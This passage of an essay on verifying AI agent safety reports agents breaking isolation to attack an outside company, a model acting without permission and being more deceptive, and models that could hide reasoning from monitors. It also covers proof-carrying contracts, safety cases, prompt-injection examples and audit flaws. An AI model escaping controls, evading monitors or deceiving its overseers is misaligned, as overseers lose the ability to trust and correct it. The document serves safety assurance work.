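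For the database agent, the condition could be that every record present at the start (the set K₀) is still there unless its owner has approved its removal. The agent could then correct or migrate records whenever it could prove that the condition would hold, whereas read-only credentials would block all such changes. The contract can also require proof that a query is read-only.

The main theorem is that the contract's conditions hold at every moment from its start to its close, whatever the agent requests, even if the agent is malicious. Ciliberto and colleagues call this property compliance. The theorem requires a sound proof checker, tool models that leave out no real effect, an Airlock that runs as specified, and a control routine that starts the contract in a compliant state and keeps it compliant between calls.

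Compliance alone doesn't prove safety, because it concerns the state that the contract describes, which can differ from the world. For example, a payment can be within budget in the records even though the bank has charged an extra fee. The paper therefore needs two more assumptions to prove safety. **Fidelity** means that the records continue to describe the world correctly. It would fail if the log showed that the owner had approved a removal when they hadn't. **Adequacy** means that if the records comply with the contract and describe the world correctly, the world has the protection people wanted. It would fail if the company wanted to keep its customers' data private but the contract only prohibited deleting it. The kernel can check a proof that the formal conditions imply a formal definition of safety, but people still have to decide whether that definition is what they want.

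The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish its work. An agent that can't find a proof can't act, even if the action would be harmless.

### Isolation that did not hold

To make the guarantee cover every agent, Ciliberto and colleagues also assume isolation, which means that the agent can affect the protected system only through calls that the Airlock has checked. This assumption is a stronger version of assumptions 3 and 4 for the read-only account.

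In July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents took part in a test of hacking skill. METR reported in August that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company outside the test. OpenAI concluded on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible.

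A proof that assumed the agents were isolated would still have been valid, but it wouldn't have applied to those runs. Isolation therefore needs its own evidence, such as attempts to break out and monitoring that doesn't rely on the same barrier.

Ciliberto and colleagues say that none of their assumptions depends on the agent. This is logically correct, because isolation is a property of the surrounding system, but the evidence for isolation does depend on how capable the agent is. An agent skilled at hacking may find a server flaw that no ordinary user would. A company that replaces its agent with a more capable one should therefore test the barrier again, even though the proof hasn't changed.

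Isolation also has to cover the company that runs the model. If the agent sends the data it reads to an outside provider's model, the provider receives that data even when the Airlock checks every tool call.

### Incomplete rules, permitted harm and lost work

One objection to all these designs is that people leave things out of the rules. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. They suggest that AI assistants could draft contracts and look for outcomes that satisfy a contract but that nobody would want, and that people could reuse contracts that others have reviewed. These steps should find many gaps, but they can't show that none remain. Yin's analysis suggests that this is because no general procedure can decide whether an action is dangerous, even though a computer can decide whether an agent stayed within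 fixed limits.

An agent can also do harm through actions that the rules allow. Tallam and Miller describe a PDF with a hidden instruction to forward a file to an outside address. CaMeL prevents the instruction from adding a step to the plan, but the instruction may still appear in a summary, and the user may then follow it. Secrets can also leak in less obvious ways. If a program makes one harmless web request for each unit of a secret number, anyone who can count the requests learns the number.

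Tallam and Miller would limit such loops and scan everything the agent shows the user. The limit is a firm rule, but the scan would rely on a language model to recognise suspicious text, so it would reduce the risk without ruling it out. Willison objects to such filters because an attacker can keep trying until something gets through, so he considers a 99% detection rate a failing grade in security.

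The loss of usefulness is partly deliberate. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) quotes a paper whose designs "explicitly prevent" agents "from solving arbitrary tasks". Asking users to approve blocked actions restores some of the lost usefulness, but users who receive too many requests start approving them without reading them. Tallam and Miller therefore suggest allowing low-risk reading after a basic check, asking for a quick confirmation before changes within the user's own files, and keeping the full checks for actions that are irreversible or affect outsiders.

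Proof-Carrying Contracts could restrict the agent less, because it may do anything it can prove acceptable. But nobody knows yet how often agents could find the proofs in time, or how much this would cost. The paper leaves that evaluation to later work and says it should count completed tasks as well as violations, since an Airlock that rejected everything would have no violations.

Protection is least disruptive when the harmful action is easy to name and the agent rarely needs it. Railway, for example, delays volume deletions by 48 hours. An agent can still request a deletion when a customer wants one, and the main drawback is that the data takes two more days to disappear.

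## Safety cases, audits and certificates

Before a company lets an agent work on its servers, someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. The company may have test results, monitoring records and a proof about permissions, each of which supports a different claim. A safety case combines them in one argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

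Engineers have for decades written safety cases for facilities such as nuclear plants and oil platforms. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers of the most capable AI systems should also have to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In the paper, "safe enough" means posing no unacceptable risk, so somebody must first say which risks are acceptable.

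A safety case needs a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. A good one also lists what is uncertain, so readers know where to look for mistakes.

### A case for the database agent

Suppose a company wants its agent to migrate a database in 100 sessions. The claim is that there is less than a 1% chance that the agent will permanently destroy customer records without approval during this work. The argument is that records are lost only if three protections all fail:

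| Protection | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent won't send an unapproved delete command | None in 3,000 test sessions, so at most about 0.1% of sessions, or a 10% chance over the whole migration | Engineers had cleared the test disk of stray tokens |
| If it sends one, the server will refuse | A proof that the agent's account can't delete production records, with a 10% chance that the engineers misread the settings | The proof assumes that the agent can't reach another credential |
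| If the server obeys, someone will notice in time to restore the data | In drills, the monitor caught 54 of 60 planted deletions in time, so it misses about 10% | The monitor reads only the log of the agent's own account |

Each protection has about a 10% chance of failing. Multiplying the three gives 0.1%, which is well inside the limit.

The weakest step is the multiplication, because it is valid only if the protections fail independently. All three doubts concern a stray token within the agent's reach, like the one the PocketOS agent found. If this agent found one too, it would be in a situation the tests never included. The proof wouldn't apply to the token, and the provider would log the deletion under the token owner's name, which the monitor doesn't check.

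Let s be the probability that the shared assumption is false, and suppose the worst, that all the protections then fail. Let q be the chance that each fails for reasons of its own. With k protections, the chance that all of them fail is

s + (1 − s) × q^k

If s is 5%, a q of about 5.3% gives each protection the same 10% chance of failing as before.

| Protections | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with the shared assumption |
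|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | One in ten billion | 5.00% |

The claim of less than 1% therefore fails, and more evidence of the same kind can't fix that. Ten test reports leave the same 5% as one if every test ran on a cleared disk. The company could instead search the real disk for credentials. If that cut s to 0.5%, the total would fall to about 0.5%. Alternatively, the company could add a protection that doesn't depend on the same assumption, such as a continuous copy of the database in storage that no credential on the disk can open. If engineers could restore the records from that copy nine times in ten, the total would again be about 0.5%.

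### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for training by reinforcement learning. The company thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such training run of a frontier model. Ideally these would be safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

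The guidelines divide the technical work into training the model to behave well, containing it, and monitoring it. A Chinese news report by Bu Shuqing, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure around them:

1. The team that wants to train a model writes the safety case.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
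3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a research head, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is valid.
5. If a new problem might invalidate the case, such as a newly found security flaw, a plan for pausing all the affected runs takes effect at once.

A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. This is stricter than the arrangement in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that staff were then expected to pause an activity if they couldn't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert was false.

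The written dissent addresses a known weakness of safety cases: the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the main dangers, in part because the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe. A dissenter from the same company may share its assumptions too, but at least has the job of questioning them.

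*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use inside or outside the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that following them fully would be a great improvement but still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about their reliance on lists of measures. This seems a fair criticism, because a safety case has to show why the measures are enough, and a list shows only what the company did. He would also count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even when a barrier stops it. That would improve the evidence, since a record of successful breaches alone can't show how much a company depends on its barriers.

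OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the processes the company had introduced by 18 November. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before outside release. It also relies on four layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can limit the harm.

Monitoring and testing can also share an assumption, that a model writes down what it intends to do. OpenAI says monitoring works better when a model writes down its intention to cheat, and tests of a model's behaviour often rely on the same written reasoning. If a model stopped writing down such intentions, both safeguards could weaken at once. During training and before deployment, OpenAI measures how well it can monitor its models, which is a sensible way to check this assumption.

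### What an aviation certificate asserts

In the United States, an airliner needs two main certificates from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA issues a type certificate when it finds that the design meets a published list of requirements, and an airworthiness certificate when it finds that a particular aircraft matches that design and is in a condition for safe operation. Neither certificate means that the aircraft won't crash. Together they amount to a guarantee for a stated set of conditions, because they apply only within limits on such things as weight, speed and maintenance.

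A regulator couldn't base such a certificate on flight tests alone, because a target of 10^−9 would take billions of hours to test. DO-178C, the usual standard for software, requires stricter development and checking the more harm a failure could do, but it doesn't require a measured failure rate. For the most critical programs, people other than the developers must carry out many of the checks. The certificate is therefore partly a statement about how people developed and checked the software.

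A certificate can also be wrong. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor on the aircraft was faulty. Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would react correctly within seconds.

A frontier model would be harder to certify than an airliner. An airliner's certified design stays fixed unless the regulator approves a change, while AI developers replace their models every few months or even weeks. Aircraft engineers also have a long record of how aircraft fail and can use physics to calculate the loads on a wing. Nobody can similarly calculate how a new model will respond to a stray token. There is also no agreed list of requirements for frontier models, so an inspector would have nothing definite to check one against.

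### The wording of developers' statements

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did not have enough evidence to conclude that Astra lacked the capabilities that level describes, but it was not claiming that Astra had them. The same is true of almost any model, since failed tests never completely exclude a capability, but OpenAI's decision to say it about Astra was still informative. Help Net Security reported that the company had "preliminary evidence" that the model might meet the threshold. That was enough to justify precautions, which included monitoring all use of Astra with tools. In September, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level, which is a claim that Astra has the capabilities and can be proved by successful tests.

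Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 5.5 had not crossed a capability threshold is a stronger claim than "cannot rule out". It is a claim of inability, so test scores below the threshold support it only together with a judgement about how much better the model could have done. Checking the finding therefore requires knowing how far below the threshold the scores fell and how much effort went into drawing out the model's best performance. The finding also does not show how often the model misbehaves in use, since an agent far too weak at hacking to cross any threshold could still delete a customer's database every week.

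| Statement | Kind of claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI can't rule out that GPT-6 Astra is at the Critical level | Neither "can" nor "cannot" | Early signs of the capability |
| Claude Opus 5.5 did not cross a threshold (Anthropic) | "Cannot", above the threshold | Failed attempts, and a judgement about what they missed |
| GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | "Does", in tests | Rates for both models in the same tests |
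| OpenAI's training systems have no access to the live internet | "Never", under assumptions | The network's design, and attempts to break out |
| New requirements give OpenAI "greater confidence to safely move forward" | None of the three | A stated level of confidence, which is missing |

The third statement was one of OpenAI's two reasons for cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. The other was that the model tended to go ahead without permission. A developer needs much less evidence to withhold a model than to release one. Bad results in a fair set of tests are enough to withhold it, even if nobody knows how closely the tests resemble real use.

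OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to escape its training systems. When they fail, that is good evidence that the attacks they tried don't work, but a model from the same family as the one it is meant to contain may overlook the same escape routes.

### Whether behavioural tests can verify what governments ask for

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that regulators rely on tests for something that tests can't establish. The argument has four steps:

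1. Laws and official guidance increasingly call for evidence that a model lacks certain properties, such as a hidden objective.
2. Behavioural tests, including red-teaming, record only what a model does.
3. A model that hides its objective during tests leaves the same record as a model that has none.
4. Tests therefore can't verify that the objective is absent.

They don't extend this to every safety claim. Tests are often adequate for measuring bias or robustness and for showing that a model has a capability.

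The third step is correct for a model that hides its objective perfectly. A model that hides it imperfectly will sometimes reveal it, so passing thorough tests should make this kind of hidden objective less likely, but it can't make perfect concealment less likely. The argument therefore gets stronger as models become better at recognising tests.

Seth and Sankarapu also want evidence from inside the model. One tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of strategically deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. At those rates, if one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, about ten of every 11 flags would be false. Such work also requires access to a model's weights, which outside evaluators rarely have.

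One proposal is a voluntary trial in which an outside evaluator would reproduce three results inside secure hardware that keeps the model's weights secret. The first result would come from a probe, the second from disabling parts of the network to see whether the safe behaviour disappears, and the third from comparing the model before and after safety training. The evaluator would publish the outcome whether or not the results held up. Probing is feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but producing all three results for the largest models is not.

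They think the strongest objection to this proposal is that a probe might work for the wrong reason, and people would then trust evidence that only looks deeper. They answer that three methods are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. This is reasonable if the methods are independent. If all three use the same examples of deception, they may all miss a kind that isn't among the examples.

The best reply to Seth and Sankarapu's main argument is that a company can make a system safe without knowing whether the model has a hidden objective. An agent can't delete the production database if its credentials don't give it access, whatever its objective. Seth and Sankarapu agree that such controls limit the risk, but only while the controls work, and the escape of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents showed that they are right. They also say that legislation often concerns the model itself, but whether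 that is true depends on what the legislation says.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, puts its main duties on large developers of frontier models.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
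|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Model evaluations and risk analysis, with written reasons why the remaining risk is acceptable | The developer's own assessments of catastrophic risk, under a framework that it writes itself |
| Disclosure | A report on each model to the EU's AI Office | A public framework, a public report with each new model, and reports of critical incidents to the state |
| Outside check | Evaluation by independent experts, with exceptions, for example if the developer searches and can't find qualified ones | The developer must say how far outsiders were involved, but needn't involve any |

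The EU code comes closer than SB 53 to requiring a safety case. The written justification must cover the safety margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which amounts to an argument with stated doubts. SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. A company could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it, though outsiders could then read and criticise it.

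Both sets of rules require a developer to assess and manage the risk of losing control of a model, but not to prove that the model has no hidden objective, which would be more demanding. Seth and Sankarapu's criticism is about what an outsider can verify, which they separate from what satisfies a law. They rate verification under the EU rules as partly achievable if outsiders get more access, and they put SB 53 in their worst category because outsiders lack the access needed to check its claims. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so Seth and Sankarapu overstate the change when they write that it dropped the civil penalties in SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. SB 53 did drop that bill's requirement for outside audits.

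OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices fit both sets of rules. OpenAI applies the framework's risk process to models it has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally that might get around human oversight. The September training guidelines therefore cover a stage that the framework mostly leaves out.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53's approach. They argue that because AI changes so fast, early rules may entrench policies that don't work, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. The law is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the claims. They concede that California still has to strengthen its capacity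 for evaluation and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. New York has since adopted a similar framework, and so has Illinois, with SB 315.

### Who does the checking

Accountants distinguish an audit, which checks whether a company's records are accurate, from assurance, which also examines how the company produces them. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to AI. In the paper's terms, an audit mainly examines what a system does, usually after deployment, while assurance also covers how people build and run it, from the first plans onwards. For the database agent, an auditor might count unapproved deletions in the logs, and an assurance team would also ask who issues credentials and whether anyone reads the alerts.

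They tried their method on a tool for labelling business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing, and found it usable in both. But they assume, without testing, that good processes lead to better systems. A favourable assurance report is therefore indirect evidence about how a system behaves, rather like the part of an aircraft's certificate that covers how its software was written.

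Errors in an audit can go unnoticed. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined a common check on safety benchmarks, in which auditors change the wording or layout of questions and see whether the scores move when they should. In their own code, one layout change never reached the scoring program for two of the five benchmarks. The change could not have affected any model's scores there, and a reader would have mistaken the unchanged scores for stability. Elsewhere, the software could read only 44% of a model's answers and counted the rest as wrong. They also found a fault that had been introduced by the fix for another.

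None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark passed all six of their proposed checks. None could have, because they had not yet fully implemented two of the checks. A case study of two small models can't show how common such faults are, but it does show that a reader can't detect them from the published scores.

Independence addresses a different problem, the developer's interest in the result. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, and two organisations that study the inner workings of models, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert action against the developer's intentions:

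1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

The second claim rests on failed attempts to elicit the behaviour, and the third on a record of use. Both depend on the fourth, because a clean test or record means little if nobody would have recognised the behaviour. Apollo should therefore test the fourth claim hardest, for example by training a model to hide its reasoning and seeing whether OpenAI's monitors detect it.

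Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that these terms fall short of the promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

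The arrangement is also voluntary. In Britain, the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee objects to this in its report *Guardrails for Growth*, summarised in Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Developers told the committee that they wouldn't release unsafe models. But the committee found that companies use different thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, and that outside evaluators have no guaranteed access. Even AISI, the government's testing body, relies on the companies' cooperation.

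The committee wants a law under which ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply technical evidence, and a new regulator could require independent verification of safety claims, pause dangerous training or block a release. A significant change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would require a new assessment. Giving the database agent a more capable model or broader credentials would presumably count, since either could undermine the safety case the company wrote for the old system.
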